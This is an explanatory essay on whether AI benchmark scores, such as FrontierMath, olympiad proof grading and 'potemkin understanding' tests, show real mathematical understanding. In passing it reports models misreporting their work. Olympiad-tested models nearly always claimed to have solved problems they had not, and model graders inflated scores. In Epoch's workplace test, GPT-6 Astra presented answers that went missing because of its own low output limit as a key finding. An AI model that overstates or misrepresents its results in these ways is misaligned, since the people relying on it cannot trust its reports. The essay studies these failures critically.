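# Benchmarks that reward AI systems for solved problems, and whether solving shows understanding

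## What a solved problem is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. A tester gives the model each task, scores the replies and reports the share of tasks that earned credit. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that share or, when the problems are few and hard, by the number each has solved.

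Developers cite these rankings when they release a model, and policymakers treat them as evidence of what the technology can do. The order can depend on choices that few readers examine. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A plain average over all the questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, although there is no obvious reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems answer almost every question correctly. It then no longer separates them, and researchers look for harder problems.

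In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that people generally care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than about the test questions themselves, but that researchers mostly report scores as if the score and the ability were the same thing. The score is a proxy, which testers measure in place of the ability because it is easier to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

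Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality that can't be observed directly. A test can lack construct validity even if its answer key has no errors. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because contestants can't use calculators, the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how well a system handles harder numbers. Their review covered 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

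### Three ways to credit a solution

One small problem is to add up the first hundred odd numbers. The answer is 10,000, and in general the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

Under final-answer scoring, a solver gets credit when the answer matches the key, whatever reasoning led to it. If the problem is to add the first 100 odd numbers, "10,000" earns the mark for somebody who did all the additions, somebody who remembered the result, and somebody who noticed that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 come to 1, 4 and 9 and guessed the rest. The score does not distinguish any of them from a solver who can prove the general rule. The method is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, which probably explains its popularity. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Human raters had a part in 13%.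 Final-answer scoring also limits the choice of problems to those with a short answer that a program can compare with a key, and much of what research mathematicians want to know, such as whether a statement is true and why, cannot be given as a number.

In proof grading, experts or models judge whether a written argument is complete and correct, so guessing the answer is not enough. For example, a passing proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² could start by assuming that this is true for some *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *n* + 1 numbers. It holds for one number, and therefore for any number of them. The grader checks that each inference is sound and that no case is missing, but not where the argument came from, so a proof copied from a textbook can score as well as an original one. Graders can also be wrong.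 Written proofs leave routine steps to the reader, and the grader has to decide whether a missing step is routine or is where the argument fails. Two competent people can disagree about that, and a model that grades proofs makes mistakes of its own.

Formal verification takes that judgement away from the grader. The solver writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and the computer checks that every step follows from axioms and earlier steps. It cannot check that the formal statement means what the people who posed the problem had in mind. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, have no negatives, so 0 − 1 comes out as 0. Somebody stating that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² might write them as 2*i* − 1 and mistakenly start the sum at *i* = 0 instead of *i* = 1. In the natural numbers the extra term is 0, so the total is still *n*² and the proof goes through. In the integers the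 extra term is −1, so the total is *n*² − 1 and the same statement is false. The mistake does no harm here, but it shows why a person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. Nobody has to read the proof, which saves a great deal of labour but also means that a verified proof may be one that no person has followed.

### Why the inference works for people

When a student solves a hard exam problem, the teacher concludes that the student understands the material, and the teacher is usually right. But this conclusion depends on facts about people that the exam does not test. People have limited memories, so the student is unlikely to have memorized the solution to that particular problem. They have limited time, so the student cannot try thousands of approaches until one works. They also learn in broadly similar ways, from lessons, exercises and corrections, so certain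 abilities tend to develop together. A student who can solve the hard problem can nearly always solve an easier one, explain the method and spot a mistake in someone else's attempt, so the teacher does not check these abilities separately. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues more generally that limits on time, computation and communication shape the problems human minds face, and that many properties of human intelligence follow from these limits.

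A machine need not share these limits. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that a language model trains on far more text than any person reads, including more practice material and old tests than a person could memorise. It also says that computers have perfect memory, though often not verbatim. That seems too strong a claim for language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only so much and also produce text that is not in their training data.

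Familiarity with a type of problem is harder to rule out than memory of a particular one. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K and another that has seen ten thousand. To solve the next problem, the first model may still need a real search through intermediate steps, while the second may need only well-practised pattern completion. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of reasoning when it comes from the first model.

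Time is different for machines too. A computer can generate thousands of attempts at one problem and keep whichever attempt passes a check.

Open problems remove part of the difficulty. If a solution really was nowhere in the literature, no system can have memorised it. That still leaves the assumption that abilities arrive together. Developers train systems towards high scores, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that such training destroys the correlations that make a test score informative about a person. Sühr and colleagues state the underlying requirement precisely, under the name measurement invariance. Write *X* for the score on a test, *ξ* for the hidden trait that the test should measure, *g* for a group of test-takers and *F* for the distribution of scores. The test is invariant with respect to the group when

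*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

for every level *y* of the trait. In words, members of the group who have a given amount of the trait get the same spread of scores as anybody else who has that amount. If machines can reach a score with less of the trait than people need, the equation fails, and the same score means one thing for a person and another for a machine. Sühr and colleagues compare the mistake to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse.

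The main example is a personality test, and the argument needs some care when applied to mathematics. A failure of invariance gives a reason to doubt that solving a problem shows a general trait such as mathematical understanding, but not to doubt that the machine solved the problem, because a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever produced it.

### Whose understanding

"Understanding" here can mean either the system's understanding or readers' understanding. The system's understanding is what the AI system has grasped, as shown by what it can do beyond the scored task. Readers' understanding is what people learn by studying the system's solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between understanding *in* language models and understanding *with* them.

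Whether a solver understands a problem is a separate question from whether its answer helps a reader understand it. A program that prints random patterns of dots and lines might happen to print a ten-by-ten square of dots, divided by lines into a corner dot and nine nested L-shapes with 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 19 dots. A reader who studies the page can see why the first ten odd numbers add up to 100, even though the program understands nothing. A student who understands this picture well enough to teach it might write only "10,000" when asked for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers. Somebody who reads that answer learns what the sum is but not why.

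The two are still connected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* endorses an argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that how far people can understand things with a model depends notably on how much understanding there is in it. Even so, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, and readers' understanding depends on the reader as well as on the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) cites Myles Burnyeat's view that a speaker who expresses knowledge can thereby pass it on, while a speaker who expresses understanding often does not. Others reply that it passes on well enough when the listener already has the right concepts. On either view, a proof can be complete, correct and public while most of the people who read it come away with no idea why the theorem is true. (What makes one correct proof explain more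 than another is a separate dispute.)

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Testing whether a system understands requires an account of understanding that translates into tasks. The philosopher Alison Hills offers one for understanding *why* something is so, centred on an ability Hills calls "cognitive control". Hills's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it, is the belief that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. A person can pick up this belief from someone else with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. Understanding requires the ability to work with that connection. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in a similar but not identical case.

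Such a test is easy to write for the odd numbers, for example by asking for the sum of the first hundred even numbers. Each even number is one more than the odd number before it, so the total is 10,000 + 100. Somebody who knows why the odd numbers make a square can usually see how to adjust the picture, unlike somebody who has only memorised "10,000" and has no picture to adjust.

According to Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding*, epistemologists widely agree that understanding why something is so consists partly in abilities of this kind, such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Sullivan disputes the further idea that this makes understanding a form of practical know-how, because ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, I have to be someone who would have noticed if it were green. A tester can use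 the list of abilities without settling this dispute about how understanding relates to knowledge.

Other accounts place understanding in a system's internal representations or algorithms. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call these accounts model-based and raise two difficulties. First, researchers have no agreed way to say which internal properties count, or to detect them reliably. Second, an internal representation that made no difference to behaviour would hardly amount to understanding. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapply it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

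### The view that success is enough

Some people would say that this asks too much, and that reliable success on new problems is all the understanding we can require. This view is easier to defend than it may sound, because nobody has direct access to another person's grasp of a subject, and we judge whether colleagues understand something by what they manage to do. If a critic insists that a successful system still lacks something, either the lack would show up as failure on some further problem, which testers should then add to the test, or it would never show up, in which case it is hard to say what the critic is worried about. The view resembles some respected ideas, among them Wittgenstein's idea that to understand a word is to be able to use it, and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text alone.

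Chen and colleagues offer a case that seems to count against the view that solving new problems shows understanding. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and answers 83% of the test questions correctly. EQUATION uses Newton's formula and answers only 76% correctly, because the formula ignores air friction. If understanding consists in test performance, then LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, which is implausible for a table. But defenders of the view have a good reply. Their claim is about *new* problems, and LOOK-UP fails for any time that is not in its table.

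A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block is harder to answer this way. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. No conversation would be new to such a machine. If succeeding is the same as understanding, the defender seems forced to say that the table understands. The defender does better to claim only that success on new problems is sufficient evidence of understanding. Nobody could build Block's table, and Millière and Buckner argue that language models are not machines of that kind, since they produce novel text and can memorise only a limited amount.

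On the modest version, a lot depends on what counts as new. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION's success at predicting falls in a vacuum would show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests would narrow the possibilities, but any finite set of results leaves some choice about how far to generalise. Training towards the test makes it even harder to tell how far the results generalise, as Goodhart's law suggests: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a system can miss a question for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a confusing answer format.

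Hills's account and the success view both judge a solver by what it can do, so they differ less than their slogans suggest. For a defender of the success view, solving more problems is enough, whereas Hills also wants the solver to follow explanations and give them. This difference seldom matters with human solvers, because people who can solve the problems can usually explain them too, but testers have to check whether an AI system can do both.

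## FrontierMath and scoring by the final answer

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems. It tests whether a system can solve a problem, but not whether it can explain the solution. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, released it in November 2024 because the leading models were scoring almost equally well on GSM8K and similar tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The leading models at first solved fewer than 2% of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, saw some of the research-level problems and thought AI systems might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

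### What the program checks

Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the scoring procedure. The model receives a problem and may reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A program compares the answer with the key and awards one point for a match and nothing otherwise. The model is also instructed to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

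A test like this works only to the extent that its answers are hard to guess. If the problems had yes-or-no answers, random guessing would score about 50%. Glazer and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*, therefore asked for answers that a solver would have less than about a 1% chance of guessing without doing most of the mathematics. The right answer to one of the public problems, as Epoch first worded it, was 281,718,171,540.

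Epoch sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles exploratory problems from early in a doctorate. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent a few weeks on a research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program could check.

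A proof that two kinds of object are really the same doesn't give a number to submit, so the problem writer has to find a consequence of the theorem that solvers can calculate. The solver can then get the answer without proving the theorem.

### From 5% to saturation

When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Across all runs, the models Epoch had tested had solved only three of the problems in total. 量子位 (QbitAI) adds that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not fully justified. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

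Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, in autumn 2025. A second run also solved six, but some were different, and the two runs together solved eight. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

By then OpenAI had found more errors in the problems than it expected, and Epoch began a review in which AI models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original 50. So some of the rise in scores during 2026 probably comes from better answer keys rather than better models.

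On the corrected set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Two of the 43 problems are public, so 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones, each worth 2.4 points. 量子位 (QbitAI) reports 90.2% for Fable 5, equivalent to one more problem solved.

Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. This means that some system has answered each problem correctly in some run, not that any one system answers all of them correctly every time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that a test is obsolete only when most systems score above 90%, not when only the best two or three score around 95% or more. Tier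 4 had not reached that point in September, when OpenAI's own table listed Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, about 24 points below Astra. But the tier could no longer show whether a new model was better than Astra, which is what people mostly wanted from it.

FrontierMath scores have risen very fast, which shows that AI systems can find correct answers to research-level questions when somebody already knows the answers and they are short enough to check. The scores don't measure whether the systems could also explain why the answers are right.

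### A right answer without an argument

Straight lines joining every pair of a set of points on a circle cut the disc into regions. If no three lines cross at the same spot, one point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8, five give 16 and six give 31. A solver who wrongly assumes that the number doubles with each added point will still get the five-point question right.

A correct argument starts with the empty disc, which is one region, and adds the lines one by one. A new line that crosses no earlier line cuts one region in two, so the total goes up by one. Each earlier line that it crosses takes it into a further region, which it also cuts in two. The number of regions is therefore 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. There is one line for every pair of points. There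 is one crossing for every four points, because four points on a circle form a quadrilateral and its two diagonals cross once. So

regions = 1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4).

Five points give 1 + 10 + 5 = 16, and six give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The formula also explains why doubling works up to five points. It can be rewritten as C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + C(*n* − 1, 2) + C(*n* − 1, 3) + C(*n* − 1, 4). The doubling rule gives 2 to the power *n* − 1, which equals this sum plus the later terms, starting with C(*n* − 1, 5). Up to five points the later terms are all zero, so the two agree. At six points the doubling rule has one extra term, C(5, 5), which is 1.

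A tester can ask about six points to catch the person who doubles, but a more careful guesser is harder to catch. Suppose the question is about 100 points, for which the answer is 3,926,176, a number nobody would guess blindly. A program can count the regions for one to seven points, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and 57, then take the differences between neighbours, the differences between those, and so on. After four rounds the differences are all 1. A solver who assumes that this continues can extend the list to 100 points and get full credit without ever thinking about lines and crossings.

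Mathematicians also look for patterns in small cases, and spotting the right one takes skill, so I wouldn't call this cheating. A system that does it well on hard problems has a real ability. But the doubling rule also looked convincing after five cases. Only the argument about lines and crossings shows which pattern continues, and final-answer scoring gives no credit for that argument.

Epoch's *Beyond benchmark scores* (2025) examined how OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached its answers on FrontierMath problems. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 records of the reasoning it wrote while working. The records showed extensive mathematical knowledge, and the model could often produce the relevant theorem, even an obscure one. But its reasoning was much looser than a mathematician's. It would form a conjecture from a few calculations or a general impression, then proceed as if it were true without trying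 to prove it. One mathematician compared the model to a graduate student who has read widely and can name many results and authors, but has not digested them.

This is good evidence that scoring by the final answer had missed gaps in the argument, though 29 records from one model are a small sample, and o3-mini is long out of date. Mathematicians may also learn less from reading the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

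Some evidence suggests that the shortcuts have become less common. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved. According to 量子位 (QbitAI), Pantone said that AI systems used to find numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. This is only one problem out of 43, though Pantone is best placed to judge it.

### Grading the whole proof

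In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested AI models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). They ran the test within hours of the problems' release, so the models could not have trained on the solutions. They initially tested six models, including o3-mini-high, o1-pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave each four attempts at every problem. Two graders with olympiad experience marked each proof on the contest's seven-point scale.

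Each of these models averaged under 5% of the points, and none of the nearly 150 proofs earned full marks. Yet models of this generation were doing very well on AIME, the answer-only contest through which students qualify for the olympiad. A teacher would expect a student who did that well on AIME to write at least a few decent proofs.

The graders sorted the mistakes into faulty logic, unjustified assumptions, failure to find a workable approach, and slips in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Models called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it, or checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern always held. Some habits seemed to come from training on final answers. One model found that every even number met a problem's condition but answered 2, apparently out of a habit of giving a single number. The models also nearly always claimed to have solved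 the problem. When the researchers used two models instead of people to grade the proofs, the scores were up to 20 times too high.

These results went out of date almost immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that spring, earned about a quarter of the points on the same olympiad. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary English. By October 2026, the best system in the third round of First Proof (2026), where mathematicians grade proofs of research problems, had solved nine out of ten problems.

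So the 2025 scores are not good evidence of what models can do now. They are still useful for comparing two ways of scoring, since the same models did very well by one and very badly by the other. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a milder case of this with ProofGrid, a set of tests in which models write and check proofs in a very simple logical notation. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about 22% on a part of FrontierMath where the average team of human mathematicians scored about 19%, but on ProofGrid it was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models. They also found that models often wrote proofs with a faulty step and then rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. Formal logic is a narrow subject, and a model can lose points there for clumsy notation. But a model that makes an inference in one place and rejects it in another has not fully grasped it, even if its final answer is correct.

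### Contamination and private problems

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them. It can happen by accident, when developers collect web pages that contain the test or discuss its solutions, or on purpose, if a developer wants a higher place on the leaderboard. The model may then answer correctly from memory.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, whose questions have been public for years. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, and for 13.8% they found much of the wording together with the correct answer. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe the key people or things indirectly while requiring the same knowledge. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The drop suggests that the models relied on familiar wording,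 though the indirect questions may just be harder to follow. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose accuracy did not fall, which is a little suspicious.

In another experiment, they hid one of the wrong options in each question, told the model which option was right, and asked it to supply the missing text. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time on average. This result is harder to explain without contamination, because knowing the subject doesn't tell a model how a test writer phrased a wrong answer. Some MMLU questions do have stock options such as "True, False", which a model could guess. All six models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how much contamination there is in current ones.

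Keeping the problems private prevents the usual kind of leak, in which answers are copied from the web. Epoch can therefore let models search the web during the test, as researchers normally do when they look up papers.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, however, and has access to much of it, including private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that before the June 2026 update, OpenAI held all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. A model trained on the problems with shared solutions should do better on those than on the rest. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant.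 This comparison could miss a modest advantage, since Epoch held back only 20 problems in Tier 4, but it doesn't support the suspicion that access explains the scores.

A tester also has to show the problems to the model, usually by sending them to a company's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through a different company for this reason.

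Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone who notices a mistake in a public test can report it, but few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could check the private FrontierMath problems, which may be why so many errors lasted until 2026. Even the public problem with the twelve-digit answer contained an error. Epoch had misstated the question, and several models gave an answer that was correct for the question as written but did not match the key.

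Keeping a problem private doesn't stop a solver from being familiar with its type. It also doesn't affect the solver who extends a pattern to 100 points, since that solver has never seen the answer.

### A test on Epoch's own work

In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that it could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalises known results or applies techniques from one field to another. By May 2026, Greg Burnham, who runs Epoch's benchmarks, thought that the classic reasoning test was finished and that new tests would have to give up at least one convenience, such as short tasks or easy grading.

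*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a later Epoch test that is harder to grade. It uses work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric that lists what Epoch would expect from an employee, and the score is the share of the rubric that the model's work meets. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

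In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models, whose work was again graded by hand. None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

One possible reason is that models with equal totals can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that in September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the mathematics version of the index but was behind Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version. The gap also calls for some caution because, with around a dozen tasks, one or two bad results can move an average by several points. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and judged the work, so another organisation might rank the models differently.

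How the models failed is more informative than the averages. In the October round, they did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one.

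In another failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4 a few weeks earlier, had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A researcher who understood the experiment would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the experiment again. No FrontierMath problem would have exposed this mistake, because the benchmark supplies the questions and, in most cases, someone has already checked that they have answers.

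## Tests that ask models to use the concepts they can define

Epoch's staff had to mark the models' work by hand. An easier way to check whether a correct answer reflects understanding is to ask a model about the same thing twice, in different ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this with concepts that models can define, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

One of their examples is the ABAB rhyme scheme. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

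### Why a few questions are usually enough

An exam asks only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

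The formal version starts with all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each text *x* a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *H*,

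if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

In words, anybody who gets the keystone questions right has the whole concept right.

Suppose that people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some think the pattern is 5-8-5 instead of 5-7-5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem qualifies. Then a single 5-8-5 poem about summer is a keystone, because both groups accept it and only people who know the rule reject it. A machine that applies the correct rule to every poem except those about winter, where it accepts anything, would reject the summer poem and pass the test, but it would wrongly accept many winter poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call each such error a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs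 from the correct one, *c*.

They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. Strictly, it would be enough if models had no misunderstandings that people lack. Their conclusion follows from the definitions, and the condition is close to the measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues require.

The premise about people is more doubtful. The function *f* gives one fixed answer to each question, so it does not allow for slips. Somebody who knows the haiku rule but miscounts one line has, strictly speaking, an *f* that differs from *c*. If *H* includes people who make slips, hardly any short test is a keystone even for people. If *H* excludes them, a fair comparison must also exclude models' slips, so the experiments need a way to tell a slip from a misunderstanding.

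### Defining a concept, then using it

The first experiment treats a correct definition as the keystone. It covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example fitted the concept (2,030 answers). In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions (224 responses). In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit (791 edits).

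The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is easy to misread. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. (In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

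A second experiment tested models for incoherence. Researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The score is how often the model's two answers conflict, so it involves no human judgement. The table gives plain percentages, with the doubling removed.

| Model | Misclassified | Failed to generate | Failed to edit | Contradicted its own example |
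|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The third procedure is automatic and works on any subject. When a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and marks its own answers in a separate query. It also writes and marks slightly wrong answers, so that approving everything doesn't improve its result. If the model rejects an answer it meant to be right, or accepts one it meant to be wrong, then either the answer or the marking was wrong. The procedure misses cases where a model approves its own mistake, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. Across nine models the result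 was 0.62, which is again double the share of unexpected marks, about 31%.

In one case, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then generated a question about how two people are related if a grandfather of one person's father and a grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins. This is right because the father and the mother are second cousins, but the same model then marked the answer wrong.

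The lower bound may be too high. A model that tries to write a slightly wrong answer may accidentally write a defensible one, and if it then marks that answer as correct, the procedure counts a failure of understanding. This might help explain why OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted its own examples less than 2% of the time in the second experiment but gave unexpected marks 33% of the time in the third.

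### Misunderstanding or carelessness

How often would people fail these tasks? Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure this. They print examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students can and do memorise definitions without being able to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* also concedes that academic exams do not always reflect students' abilities. The LessWrong author still doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time, and that seems fair for rhymes. (The post also halves the generation and editing rates, which seems to be a mistake, because the researchers had doubled only the classification rate.)

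It is less clear that people who understand the psychological biases would pass the test. The classification examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority's answer was treated as correct. Whenever they split two to one, the psychologist in the minority gave an answer that would have been marked wrong for a model. The rate of such splits would have been a useful human baseline.

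Some of the generation failures may also come from breaking conditions that have little to do with the concept. One prompt asked for an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". Several game theory prompts required every number in a payoff table to be different. Each model also wrote only one response per concept, so its generation rate is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way.

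Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a definition alone was too easy a test of understanding. They also required models to classify some examples correctly, then tested them on ten further questions. Performance improved only modestly. But if a model has to get all ten right, the standard is demanding, because a solver with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would succeed only about 60% of the time.

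The incoherence scores are the paper's best evidence because they don't depend on anyone's labels. GPT-4o contradicted its own examples about a third of the time, so it can't have been applying one stable but mistaken idea of each concept. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it disagreed with the human labels on about a quarter of the classification questions. Either it has stable misconceptions or some of the labels are debatable.

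R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, had the lowest incoherence scores. This suggests that many of GPT-4o's contradictions came largely from answering immediately, without checking. That isn't the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash also answers without those steps and contradicted itself only 5% of the time.

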